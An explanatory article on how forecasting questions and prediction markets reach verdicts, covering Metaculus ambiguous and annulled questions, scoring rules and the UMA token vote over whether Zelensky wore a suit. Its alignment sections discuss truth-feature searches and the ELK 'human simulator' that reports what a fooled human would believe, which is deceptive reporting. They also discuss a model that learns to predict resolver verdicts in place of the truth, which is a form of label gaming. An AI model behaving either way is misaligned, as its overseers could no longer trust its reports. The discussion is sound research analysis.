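# Disputed and Human-Decided Outcomes in Forecasting Questions

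## How a forecasting question gets its answer

A forecasting question asks about something that has not happened yet, and its wording should let anyone check the answer afterwards. On platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, people answer with probabilities and earn points for accuracy. On prediction markets, they trade contracts that pay out if the answer is Yes. Both need a resolver to declare the answer, who may be a moderator, a committee, an exchange, a group of voters or an AI system. The resolver applies the question's resolution criteria, which are the written rules for what counts as Yes or No and which sources determine the answer.

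The verdict determines who gets the points or the money. Researchers who train or test AI systems on old questions also use it as the label, which records whether a forecast was right. In both uses, people tend to treat the verdict as if it were the event itself, and it usually does match what happened.

### From wording to score

Good Judgment Open's *What will be the US civilian unemployment rate (U3) for May 2025?* (2024) is a very simple forecasting question. It opened on 1 November 2024 with eight possible answers, from "less than 3.9%" to "5.7% or more". The criteria named one source, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' official rate as published in the Federal Reserve's economic database "when first released". Forecasting stopped on 31 May 2025, six days before the scheduled release. By then 54 people had made 351 forecasts, and the crowd put 67% on "at least 4.2%, but less than 4.5%"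 and 23% on the range just below. The platform declared the first of these ranges correct.

The words "when first released" establish which figure counts if the unemployment rate is later revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025) notes that the last five years of seasonally adjusted household data remain open to revision. Without those words, a rate first published as 4.2% and later corrected to 4.1% would leave two defensible answers. Another Good Judgment Open question about the same statistic, *For which month will the US next report the civilian unemployment rate* (2025), lets the first revision count. Two questions that a casual reader would take for the same can therefore have different answers.

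Platforms try to settle such matters when questions are written. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to leave the resolver little discretion, define terms, think through edge cases, and name a fallback in case a source stops publishing. They also recommend a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, under which a question is clear enough if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether its criteria came true. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" does badly on this test because states now seldom declare war and prefer "special military operations". Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* adds a check that the headline's claim is no stronger or weaker than the criteria beneath it. Only the platform's administrators may resolve a public question, and they reject most questions that would take more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

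A person performs the final step, which can lag behind the event. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the US civilian unemployment rate (U3) for November 2025?* (2025) closed to forecasts on schedule and was then marked "awaiting resolution by an admin". The rate covered the survey week of 9 to 15 November, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics published it on 16 December.

Once there is a verdict, a formula uses it to score the forecast. The Brier score, in its simplest form, adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, counting the declared answer as 1 and every other answer as 0. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The crowd's last forecast for May 2025 scores about 0.17. If the platform had declared the next range up, the same forecast would have scored about 1.35.

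Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that, in the words of its *Scores FAQ*, "actually happened". A forecast of 99% Yes earns −0.01 if the answer is Yes and −4.6 if it is No. This rule is proper, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. But the score depends on the resolver's verdict, so the best forecast is the probability that the resolver will declare Yes, which may differ from the probability that the event will happen. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that an event will happen, and expects the resolver to reject one in five true cases and never to accept a false one. The forecast with the best expected score is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

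Metaculus' pages present a question's verdict as a report of what happened. The page for *Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?* (2021) shows the verdict, No, as the answer to "Did this actually happen?"

### Event, criteria and verdict

A forecasting question involves three separate matters: whether the event happened (event truth), whether the literal criteria are met, and what the resolver declares (the verdict). The first two can differ because the criteria may depend on a particular source, a date or a form of words.

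Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and says that it follows their written text whenever possible. Some questions deliberately track what an organisation does or states, such as the number of electoral votes a candidate wins according to the Electoral College. In others, Metaculus wants "the actual truth" and accepts a source as a good enough approximation, such as the US Centers for Disease Control's count of COVID-19 deaths. In many cases, it adds, the intention is unclear. If a question is about an official statement, the criteria are unlikely to miss the event, because the statement is the event. A source used as an approximation, however, may report the event late, incorrectly or not at all.

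The named source may never publish the answer. During the US government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not survey households for October, and it did not collect the data afterwards, so no official unemployment rate exists for that month. Some share of Americans was out of work, but a question worded like the one for May could not have been answered from its named source.

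The event, the criteria and the verdict can each be Yes or No, so at least two always agree, and any one of the three can differ from the other two. For example, a question asks whether a town's new bridge will open by 30 June. It resolves Yes if the transport department's website announces the opening by that date. The bridge opens on 28 June.

In one version of the story, the department does not update its website until 2 July. A strict moderator enters No because the criteria are unmet, even though the event happened, so the label reflects what was on the website rather than whether the event took place. A real question about a North Korean missile launch was also answered No, although the launch took place, because the rules called for confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came.

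In another version, the department posts its notice at once, but the moderator relies on an old news story about delays and enters No. The event happened and met the criteria, so the correct answer was Yes. Metaculus reserves the right to re-resolve a question when somebody finds such an error.

In the remaining case, the moderator is lenient. The website announces nothing, but the local paper prints photographs of traffic on the bridge, and the moderator enters Yes because everybody took the question to be about whether the bridge opened. The verdict matches the event but goes against the letter of the rules. Each case also has a version in which the bridge stays shut. For example, if the website wrongly announces an opening by the deadline, a strict moderator enters Yes and a lenient one enters No.

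A question's criteria may not give a definite answer. If only buses may cross the bridge on 28 June, the wording does not settle whether it is "open", and the resolver has to choose a meaning or close the question without a score. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes a 2016 bet on restaurants that "regularly" sell a cultured animal product for under $100. By late 2021 it was unclear what "regularly sell" or "restaurant" required, and the parties needed an arbiter to make the question more precise as well as answer it. Some markets let token holders vote on such a choice, as one did over whether a head of state had worn a suit. In cases like these, there may be no event truth more precise than the vague word, so the verdict may be neither correct nor incorrect.

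### Truth-like features

This matters for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, because a very capable model may learn things that no human can check. The problem is how to find out what such a model treats as true.

Asking a language model whether a statement is true is not enough. The model learns by predicting text, much of it written by people who are mistaken, and further training on human approval teaches it to produce answers that people find convincing. Some researchers therefore examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a sentence. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that goes with some property of the text, such as its language or mood. A truth-like feature sorts statements roughly into true and false and respects negation, so if it marks a statement as true, it marks the denial as false.

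Collin Burns, a machine learning researcher, and his colleagues developed a way to find such features without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, writes out both a Yes and a No answer to a question. It then looks for a simple function of the activations that gives the two answers probabilities that add up to one and are away from one half. The result often separates true answers from false ones, but it does not show which group is which. Even in this simplest case, the researchers needed one more bit of information, which they got by trying both assignments and keeping the more accurate one.

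In 2022 Burns set out a larger plan as a chain of hypotheses about future models that know more than people do.

The plan starts from the guess that such a model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features. Tracking whether a statement is true, and whether a human would call it true, is useful for predicting text, but tracking whether Bill Gates in particular would call it true rarely is. Burns then supposed that a search like his could list all these features, for instance by finding one and then looking for others that don't correlate with it. One of them would be the model's own assessment of whether a statement is true, here called the truth feature.

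If all that holds, very little is left to do. Choosing among 2ⁿ candidates takes n bits of information. Burns imagined that between one and three bits would remain, and thought that even ten, enough for 1,024 candidates, would make little difference. He claimed that getting this far might be almost the whole problem.

Burns wanted to supply the last bits without labels as well. If the two candidates are "what is true" and "what a human would say", questions too hard for any human distinguish them, because the human feature should be around 50% and the truth feature should be far from it. He also considered a model that represents what a misaligned AI system would say. He suggested that such a system would have to keep track of its lies, so they should be easier to predict from its own representations than from those of its honest counterpart.

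He did not present this as established. He suspected that the models of 2022 had only the "what a human would say" feature, and he gave a 75 to 80% chance that a superhuman model would represent truth in a comparable way or that developers could easily make it do so. One reply questioned whether "report the truth" is simpler to read out of a model than "use your knowledge to give the answer that minimizes the loss". Loss is the penalty that training reduces, and it depends on the labels. Later experiments have also raised doubts about which feature label-free searches find.

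### The human simulator and the direct translator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report of the Alignment Research Center, gives a standard illustration of the danger in using human labels. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any given sequence of actions. The system's designers add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on simple scenes in which human labellers can see what happened.

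This training could produce two different reporters. The direct translator puts the predictor's internal picture of the situation into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief hacks the camera so that it shows a diamond that is gone, the human simulator answers that the diamond is still on its pedestal and the direct translator answers that it is not, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*.

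Training may not distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. If the labellers make no mistakes, both reporters give the same answers on the training scenes and so have the same loss. If a labeller does make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and the direct translator does not, so training favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues put labelling errors aside for most of their report because equal loss was already a problem. Penalties on the reporter's internal workings have not solved it. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to 32 of the 197 proposals it received in a contest, but it still described a counterexample to each main family of ideas.

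### What later answers might add

Questions that resolve after a model's training data ends seem like a good source of the missing information. Nobody knows the answer yet, so nobody can copy it from present opinion, and the model cannot have memorised it. The answer comes from later events, not from a labeller who could be fooled by a doctored video.

Such questions also bear on the choice that Burns left open. For a future event, one version of "what a human would say" is a current-belief feature, which tracks what people believe now. Those beliefs sometimes turn out to be wrong. In the Good Judgment Open question on November 2025, the crowd had put 71% on a rate from 4.2% up to 4.5% and only 25% on the next range, but the Bureau's first figure was 4.6%. A feature that copied the crowd would have done badly there, while one that drew on a better understanding of the economy might have done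 well. A single question proves little, because a poor forecast can beat a good one by luck, but the better feature should score higher over many questions.

There is no shortage of labels. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) start from the statement that "Time creates free supervision". They generated questions from news articles, hid everything published after a cutoff date, and rewarded a language model by the log score once the answers were known. After training on 5,120 such questions, the model's Brier score on 293 separate Metaculus questions improved from 0.247 to 0.179, better than the score of a model from the same family seven times its size. They aimed to improve forecasting, not to choose a feature, but the gain shows that labels of this sort carry a good deal of information, though both the training and the test measured success against verdicts.

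Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided the verdicts in the training set by reading later news to see whether each event had occurred. Turtel and colleagues discarded the examples it could not resolve with high confidence. They argue that because Gemini never saw the forecasts, its errors add noise but do not let the trained model shape its own reward. This reasonably answers the concern that a model is grading its own work, but the errors may not be random. If a transport department is always slow to update its website, or a moderator always reads a certain phrase strictly, the resulting verdicts are wrong about the event but predictable from the wording of the question.

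A capable model might predict the resolver's decisions. It could then have a resolver feature, which tracks what the resolver will declare, alongside its truth feature and its current-belief feature. Burns's test with hard questions would not reveal the resolver feature. The resolver decides after the fact, with the evidence available, so a feature that predicts the decision can be as confident as one that tracks the truth. Resolved questions would not reveal it either when the verdict matches the event, because both features then fit the label. When the verdict and the event differ, the resolver feature fits the label better, just as the human simulator fit the labeller's mistake better. A search for what a model takes to be true could therefore score very well but find the model's expectation of how a moderator, an exchange or a vote will decide. How serious this is depends on how often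 verdicts differ from events and whether a model could predict those differences.

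## Metaculus: ambiguous and annulled questions

When a Metaculus administrator cannot decide between Yes and No, for example because it is unclear whether a bridge counts as "open", they can resolve the question as Ambiguous or Annulled. Nobody who forecast on it then gains or loses points. This is easier for Metaculus than for an exchange because its forecasters stake no money that would have to be paid out or returned, although some tournaments pay prizes.

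### Two endings without a score

Metaculus reserves Ambiguous for cases in which reality is unclear, because reports conflict or the expected information never appears. Annulled is for cases in which reality is clear but the question is not. For example, the writer may not have anticipated the outcome, or the outcome may have violated an assumption behind the question, such as that a data source would keep the same method from year to year. By one estimate, about 8% of the platform's questions are annulled.

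The Ambiguous and Annulled categories overlap. Metaculus lists the loss of an expected data source as a reason for Ambiguous and an organisation's failure to provide expected information as a reason for Annulled. A question about the US unemployment rate for October 2025, which nobody measured, would fit both descriptions.

Until April 2023, Ambiguous was the only category, so an old Ambiguous label does not mean that the facts were in doubt. stanulamstan and AlyssaStevens (2022) asked on Metaculus, *If Kyiv falls in 2022, when will it happen?* Kyiv did not fall, and the question resolved as Ambiguous on 1 January 2023, although nothing was unclear. A similar question, Metaculus' *Conditional on Russia attacking Ukraine with at least one nuclear weapon before 2024*, was annulled when no such attack occurred. A conditional question has no answer if its condition fails, and Metaculus now routinely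 annuls such questions.

Leaving a question unscored also changes what a forecast on it means, because forecasters do best by giving the probability of Yes assuming the question resolves Yes or No. Suppose a forecaster gives Yes, No and an unscored ending the probabilities *y*, *n* and *a*, which add up to 1. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of *y* ln *p* + *n* ln(1 − *p*), since an unscored ending adds nothing. This is highest when *p* is *y*/(*y* + *n*). Someone who expects 20% Yes, 20% No and 60% Annulled should therefore answer 50%, and so should someone who expects 50% Yes and 50% No, so the crowd's forecast doesn't show how likely a question is to be annulled.

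### Criteria as a contract

Metaculus gives fairness as a main reason for these rules. If two careful readers reasonably interpret the criteria differently, resolving the question as Yes or No may give one of them a poor score through no fault of their own. The combined forecast is also of little use because it mixes answers to two different questions. Administrators therefore read the criteria like a contract and leave a question unscored if the outcome does not clearly match the text. The background section provides information, but the criteria override it if the two conflict.

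Resolving a question strictly by its text can produce an outcome its writer did not intend. One example, adapted from a real forecasting tournament, is a question on whether an incident will cause loss of life in the South China Sea, where several countries have rival claims. The writer has a military clash in mind, but a warship that accidentally ran over a fishing boat and killed someone would also satisfy the wording.

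Metaculus allows some common sense in interpreting questions. For example, it would read a question about a nuclear detonation in a Japanese city by 2030 as referring to a new detonation, not those in 1945. But another question, on whether Facebook would introduce a feature to explain its news feed recommendations before 2026, resolved as Ambiguous even though the facts were clear. Facebook had already introduced such a feature before the question opened, which the question's author did not know.

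When a flaw in a question comes to light while people are still forecasting, an administrator may issue a clarification, but this can hurt those who relied on the old reading. Metaculus considers a clarification most suitable when the question opened recently, when its criteria conflict, or when the new text fills a gap without changing the meaning much. In many other cases it leaves the question unscored. Flaws first reported after a question has closed must meet a higher standard of evidence. This gives forecasters a reason to speak up early instead of waiting to see which reading would help them, but it also makes a real flaw that nobody noticed in time more likely to go uncorrected in the label.

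Metaculus can re-resolve a question if the original resolution was wrong "given the information available at the time". Evidence that surfaces years later may not qualify. Question writers sometimes plan for re-resolution. An election question, for example, might resolve on the first call of the result, so that forecasters get their scores promptly, and then be re-resolved if the final count disagrees. In March 2026 the FAQ still had entries on who resolves questions, on ambiguous and annulled resolutions, and on re-resolution, according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus resolution council*.

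### The source or the truth

A question can track a source's own statements or use the source only to find out the truth, and the difference matters most when the source fails. By default, if administrators judge a source to be "defunct, obsolete, or inadequate", Metaculus tries to replace it with an equivalent, which treats the source as an approximation to the truth. A question writer can override this default by stating that the question tracks one source's publications regardless of what others publish, or that it becomes Ambiguous if the source disappears.

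*Will Russia have control of Chasiv Yar on October 1, 2024?* is an extreme example of source-tracking. The title is about a Ukrainian town, but the question resolves according to a single point on the online map of the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, when Metaculus checks it that day. The criteria give the point's latitude and longitude to a tenth of a second. An administrator can check the map in minutes, and the result leaves little to dispute. But the map shows the institute's assessment of the front, and because only one point counts, the question could resolve as No even if Russia held most of the town.

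A play-money market copied the question and added that it "Resolves the same as the original on Metaculus," so its traders were forecasting how Metaculus would read the institute's map.

A truth-tracking question stays closer to what actually happens, but the administrator has to decide more, including whether the source is still adequate. If the writer has not made clear which kind of question it is, forecasters also have to guess that.

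### Questions that cannot resolve as No

Many questions lean towards No because proof of a Yes would be hard to find. Metaculus accepts this in some circumstances, as long as the question has a clear way to resolve as either Yes or No. It warns against questions with no clear way to resolve as No. For example, if a question asks whether a foreign agency read a certain minister's e-mails in 2025, a leak or a confession would resolve it as Yes. A lack of evidence would not show that the agency hadn't read them, so the question could realistically only resolve as Yes or be annulled.

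In the formula above, *n* is then zero, so the best forecast is 100%, even for someone who thinks the agency very probably did nothing. If the agency did nothing, the question goes unscored and the high forecast isn't penalized. Metaculus considers the incentives bad unless it annuls such a question, which seems to require annulment even when proof of a Yes turns up. If so, a documented event would get no label because the question could never have resolved No.

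The writer can fix the question by adding that it resolves as No if no proof appears by a certain date. Forecasters then have a sensible question to answer, but it will resolve as No even if spying took place and stayed secret. These errors are always false Nos, and a careful reader could predict them from the criteria.

### Russian troops in Kyiv

Metaculus resolved the question *Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?* as Ambiguous. The crowd forecast was 8% on 11 February 2022 and reached 97% within days of Russia's invasion on 24 February. By early April the Russian army had withdrawn from the region around the city. The question ended with 760 forecasters and a crowd forecast of 25%.

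Forecasters disagreed over whether the fighting between 25 and 27 February, in the first days of the war, had already met a threshold of a hundred soldiers, and whether the people involved counted under the criteria. There were reports of Russian paratroopers trying to storm the presidential compound and of a Russian convoy trying to set up a base at a metro station. Ukrainian officials claimed their forces had killed around 60 saboteurs. But some of the shooting turned out to be Ukrainians firing on their own side, and three supposed saboteurs who died in Ukrainian uniforms may have been Ukrainian soldiers.

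At any given moment a definite number of Russian soldiers was inside the city limits, but nobody had a reliable count. The wording may also have been unclear, because people could reasonably disagree about whether infiltrators in enemy uniform are "troops". In 2022 the administrators had only one category for both problems, so the label does not distinguish missing information from unclear wording.

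The rules on evidence may also have mattered. *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022), part of a blog series on prediction markets, compared the question with a near copy on Insight Prediction, a small real-money market. Metaculus stood at 92% and Insight at 52%. The only difference the blogger could find was that Insight required two media sources and Metaculus one, which hardly seemed enough to explain a gap of 40 percentage points. Insight's prices were also easy to move. In its earlier market on the invasion itself, one trader had bought the vast majority of the No shares. Still, the one-source rule made a Yes easier to reach, and in wartime one mistaken report could satisfy it even if no Russian soldiers were in the city.

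On 8 May, a month after the Russian withdrawal, Metaculus (2022) opened a second question, on whether the first would resolve ambiguously. Forecasters therefore had to predict a decision by the administrators. The 28 participants ended at 50%. The question resolved as Yes, and their combined forecast scored −0.5 points over the life of the question, on a scale where a constant answer of 50% scores 0.

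The criteria were public and the fighting was over, but these forecasters did no better than chance at predicting what the administrators would decide. A resolver feature might have had little information to use here. This result is weak evidence about AI systems, because there were only 28 forecasters and a model trained on thousands of past verdicts might have detected patterns they missed.

The two forecasts can also be combined. If the chance of an unscored ending was 50% and the forecast on the main question was 25%, the implied chances were 12.5% for a verdict of Yes and 37.5% for No. These figures are rough because different crowds made the two forecasts. A new assault on Kyiv by the end of the year looked unlikely, so most of the 12.5% was probably the chance that the administrators would accept the events of February as a Yes.

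In October 2022, a Metaculus user asked *When will Ukrainian ground forces enter Russia?* (casens, 2022). Metaculus annulled the question on 30 May 2023, eight days after armed Russians fighting on Ukraine's side crossed into Russia's Belgorod region. If that raid was the reason, the new "annulled" category suited the case well, because people knew roughly who had crossed the border, but the question did not make clear whether they were Ukrainian ground forces.

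### An AI better than human forecasters

Metaculus also annulled *When will an AI program be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts?* It had 185 forecasters, whose combined estimate was August 2032.

The title does not define "humans" or "better", so the criteria have to. "Humans" might mean the typical user, the best professionals, or the crowd's combined forecast, which is often better than any individual's. "Better" depends on the set of questions, the period and the score used. Each combination gives a different standard, and an AI program could meet one years before another. If the criteria did not specify one standard, the question had several possible answers, and no single fact determined the correct label.

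The label Annulled would also fit another explanation, that the measure the question relied on was no longer available. Metaculus has changed its scoring system over the years, and in November 2024 it retired the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted and adjusted users' forecasts to try to beat the best of the community. After such changes, a long-running question about performance on the platform could still have a definite answer under its original terms, but one that nobody could calculate any more.

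Newer questions are more specific about the contest. One listed by Metaculus asks whether an AI system will beat human professionals in a forecasting tournament by 2030, and forecasters put the probability at 98%. Another asks when language models will beat superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, on a test called ForecastBench. Its ten forecasters estimated February 2028, four and a half years earlier than the date forecast on the annulled question. The earlier forecasters may have had a harder standard in mind, or many may not have updated their answers. If the annulled question had set a clear standard, the late forecasts would have scored poorly if AI had succeeded early. Because it was annulled, nobody found out whether those forecasts were wrong.

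### Starbucks by chatbot

A more recent annulment involved a question with a short horizon. Metaculus (2025) asked whether people in the US would be able to order Starbucks for delivery through one of several major AI interfaces before 2026. The question opened on 10 January 2025 as part of an annual prediction contest and was due to run until the end of the year. Metaculus annulled it after 20 days, two days before the scheduled snapshot of the forecasts. The question had 1,298 forecasters, and the crowd forecast was 75.1%.

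One possible cause is Operator, an AI agent that OpenAI released on 23 January. It could use a web browser on a person's behalf, including to order from delivery services. A customer with access could ask for a coffee, and Operator would click through the same pages as a human. This might count as ordering through an AI interface, or as using an ordinary website with an AI's help. A question writer who pictured a Starbucks service built into a chatbot could easily have left this unspecified.

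On the broad reading, the answer may have been Yes within two weeks of the question's opening. On the narrow reading, it was probably No. Bove (2026) reported in *Starbucks wants you to ask ChatGPT about what coffee to get* that Starbucks launched its AI app in April 2026, more than three months after the deadline. The label doesn't record the evidence for either reading. On the usual Brier score for yes/no questions, which runs from 0 to 1, the crowd's forecast would have scored about 0.06 if the answer was Yes and about 0.56 if it was No.

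### Resolution Councils

For a few questions, Metaculus names a Resolution Council in advance to handle unclear cases. The council is a person or group identified in the question's criteria, and the question resolves on their authority. Metaculus uses councils to make ambiguous endings less likely on questions that might be among the platform's top 1% in impact. Members are to choose the resolution that best fits the question and its criteria, and Metaculus may replace a member who is unavailable. By Metaculus' account, each council resolves its own question in the first place, although Longterm Wiki's description of the council as a mechanism for ambiguous or contested outcomes could suggest that it hears appeals.

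A council is an exception to Metaculus's usual rule that question writers should not give themselves or other Metaculus members any authority over the verdict. It can provide an answer to a vague question, but forecasters then have to predict partly what the council will decide. A forecaster who has read everything the council members have written may have an advantage over one who knows only the subject.

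An earlier version of this idea came from Parallel Forecast, a project that launched an AI Forecasting Resolution Council around 2020. The council's members were volunteer researchers with technical expertise, and any forecasting platform could ask them for a verdict. The founders wanted to make it possible to forecast on questions that are hard to settle with fixed criteria.

One such matter is what AI could do if somebody tried. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 had predicted that by 2020 a program would reach superhuman strength at the board game Othello purely by playing against itself. The founders thought the methods behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, would very plausibly have been enough. But they knew of nobody who had bothered to build the program, so a strict resolver would have marked the forecast wrong. They proposed asking experts whether an attempt with 2020 technology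 would almost certainly have succeeded. The council could also compare results across tests if researchers abandoned the one named in a question, or decide what counted as "hard-coded domain knowledge".

The most ambitious proposal was to ask how plausible a research programme would seem to a particular evaluator in three years. Such a question resolves on the evaluator's opinion, so the resolution is correct if it reports that opinion accurately. The founders wanted to choose evaluators so that forecasting the underlying matter would generally take less work than forecasting the evaluators' opinions. Forecasters would then have little reason to study the evaluator.

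They also planned a database of past verdicts and pointed out that they could choose the voters for each verdict at random. Random selection makes it less useful to know one judge's quirks, but a forecaster or a language model could still use the database to learn habits that most of the judges share.

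## The Zelensky suit market: a vague word decided by a token vote

Metaculus can leave a doubtful question unscored without much harm, but an exchange that holds its customers' money has to pay it to somebody. Polymarket, a large prediction market that runs on a blockchain, sells tokens for each outcome. A token is worth $1 if its outcome wins and nothing if it loses. Software on the blockchain holds the money and pays it out, but it needs an oracle, a procedure that supplies outside facts, to determine which outcome won. For most of its markets, Polymarket uses the oracle of UMA, a project whose token holders vote on disputed outcomes. In the summer of 2025, they had to decide whether Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, had worn a suit.

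### From proposal to vote

UMA calls its oracle "optimistic" because it accepts a proposed answer unless somebody objects. According to Polymarket, a proposer picks the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone who disagrees then has two hours to dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the outcome becomes final and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.

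A first dispute resets the request, and somebody makes a new proposal with its own two-hour window. The matter goes to a vote of UMA's token holders only if someone disputes that proposal too. The reset spares them many votes on careless errors, which are common. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that more than half of the challenges in their data were to proposals made before the market's specified resolution time.

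Once a market goes to a vote, people argue about it for a day or two on UMA's public chat channels. Voting then takes about 48 hours, which UMA's *FAQs* divide into two 24-hour stages. Voters first commit to an answer by submitting a scrambled version that nobody else can read, then reveal it in the second stage. Each vote counts in proportion to the number of tokens the voter has staked, or locked up in the voting system.

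Voters can answer Yes, No, "unknown" (which splits the payout evenly) or "too early" (for a proposal made before the outcome was settled). Under the rules in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, an answer wins only if voters cast at least 5 million tokens in total and cast 65% of all staked tokens for that answer. Otherwise the vote goes to another round. When an answer wins, the losing side of the dispute forfeits its bond. Stakers who chose a different answer or didn't vote lose 0.1% of their stake, which UMA divides among those who chose the winning answer.

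### Voting with the expected majority

UMA has no answer key, so voting "correctly" can only mean voting with the winning side. Voters are therefore, in UMA's words, "incentivized to vote with the majority".

In the final vote on the suit, No received 93.25%. A voter who had staked 10,000 tokens and voted otherwise lost 10 of them. A No voter with the same stake gained about 0.7 of a token from the losing voters' penalties, plus a share of what absent voters lost. To gain tokens rather than lose them, a voter needs to know which answer will probably win. The voter's own opinion of the president's clothes helps only as a clue to how others will vote.

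UMA relies on a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without conferring because each expects the others to choose it. If the question is who won the Super Bowl, the true answer is an obvious choice because everybody can look it up. A voter who wanted to lie would have to guess which lie the others preferred. Voters who expect one another to tell the truth therefore do best by telling it.

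The same reasoning applies to any other answer that voters expect each other to give. If they all expect No, voting No pays, whatever happened. The truth has an advantage only while voters can agree on it more easily than on alternatives such as an earlier ruling, a statement by the platform or the known opinion of a large token holder. UMA's voters, like forecasters, do best by predicting the verdict, even though their own votes decide it.

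The penalty on any single vote is small. By UMA's figures, staking earns roughly 17% a year, enough to cover about 170 losing votes, so a holder who cares about the right answer can occasionally vote for it against the majority and lose little. Persistent dissent costs more, and UMA originally set the penalty so that someone who lost or missed every vote would earn about nothing over the year. UMA also exempts votes on its own governance from the penalty for disagreeing, so that voters can give "their personal opinions". It evidently accepts that the penalty discourages such opinions in disputes.

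Nobody can appeal a UMA vote on the facts afterwards, either. Liu and colleagues point out that where a vote is final, the winning vote defines the correct outcome. They propose a further review, which UMA lacks. Anyone who thinks a vote went wrong could request it by posting a bond, and the reviewers could take stake from those who had voted for a false answer.

### Approved proposers and the rules in late 2026

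Anyone could propose an outcome during the suit market, but that changed soon afterwards. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a new version of the oracle contract, managed by Polymarket, and UMA's token holders approved it on 6 August 2025. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reported that only approved addresses could make proposals under the new version. Anyone could still dispute a proposal, according to UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025).

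Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, keeps the standard list. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires at least five recent proposals and a history of accuracy. The restriction took effect on 5 September 2025. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reported that wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in a comparison of the first month, and that the list had 177 addresses by November. That comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a different mix of markets, but removing careless proposers would be expected to reduce both. Experience helps much less with a vague word, because a proposer with a perfect record on football scores is no better placed to tell whether a jacket is part of a suit.

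In November 2026 Polymarket still told its users that anyone can propose a resolution, but Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist*, part of a handbook by members of the community, says that most proposals are limited to approved addresses. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026), which reconstructs Polymarket's resolutions from blockchain records, warns against relying on documentation alone to determine who could propose. Documentation can't prove that a particular market was open to all if it only states a general rule, or who had access last year if it only lists the addresses approved today.

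The rest of the process has changed little. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes how Polymarket's newer contracts connect to the managed version of UMA's oracle. Markets on whether a price will go up or down over a fixed period now use an automatic price feed from Chainlink, another oracle provider, and involve no vote. UMA's token holders still make the final decision on all other markets. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*, from 6 December 2026, reports that two successive Yes proposals had been challenged in a market on activity in wallets that a data company attributes to Bitcoin's unknown inventor.

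### Two markets and one outfit

Volodymyr Zelensky had worn military-style clothes in public since Russia's invasion in February 2022. At the White House on 28 February 2025, a reporter asked him why he wasn't wearing a suit. He answered that he would wear a *kostium* when the war was over. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* notes that the Ukrainian word can also mean a uniform or any coordinated outfit. On 17 April, Polymarket opened its first market on whether he would wear a suit, and Yes traded at around 6 cents. Because Zelensky had said he would wear one when the war was over, a bet on Yes was close to a bet that the war would end.

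Two markets had almost identical wording and are easy to confuse. The first ran from 17 April to 31 May 2025, according to Struct's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before June*, a page on a site that displays Polymarket data. The second, which became famous, ran from 22 May to 30 June, according to Struct's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July*. Both required that Zelensky be "photographed or videotaped wearing a suit" within the period, and both named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the source. The rules excluded old pictures and AI-generated ones, but neither text defined a suit.

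On 28 May Zelensky met the German chancellor in Berlin in a black jacket, dark trousers and black shoes. Few reporters mentioned his clothes. Polymarket Guide's *The Berlin Proposal* quotes *The New York Times* on "a black suit and a button-down shirt", while another outlet wrote of "black outerwear". Somebody proposed Yes the next day, somebody else disputed it, and Polymarket issued a clarification. The earlier market eventually resolved No. But 28 May fell within the dates of both markets, so if the Berlin outfit was a suit, both should have resolved Yes, the later one nearly four weeks before his better-known appearance.

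That appearance was at the NATO summit in The Hague on 24 June. DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* described a black blazer, a collared shirt and suit trousers. Zelensky wore no tie. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* said the jacket and trousers appeared to be of the same fabric, though less traditional in shape than classic Western tailoring. Polymarket Guide considers it the same outfit he wore in Berlin.

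This time, most outlets that reported on the event called Zelensky's outfit a suit, according to DL News. Omelchenko, in *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet*, also found the word in several major outlets. 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* noted that even a community-run Polymarket account had announced "President Zelenskyy in a suit last night."

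### Three votes

Traders proposed Yes on the strength of the NATO pictures, and UMA's token holders ended up voting three times. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results:

| Dispute | Yes | No | Too early | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 7.26% | – | 92.74% | – |
| 30 June | 6.00% | 0.24% | 93.76% | – |
| 4 July | 5.44% | 93.25% | 1.30% | 0.02% |

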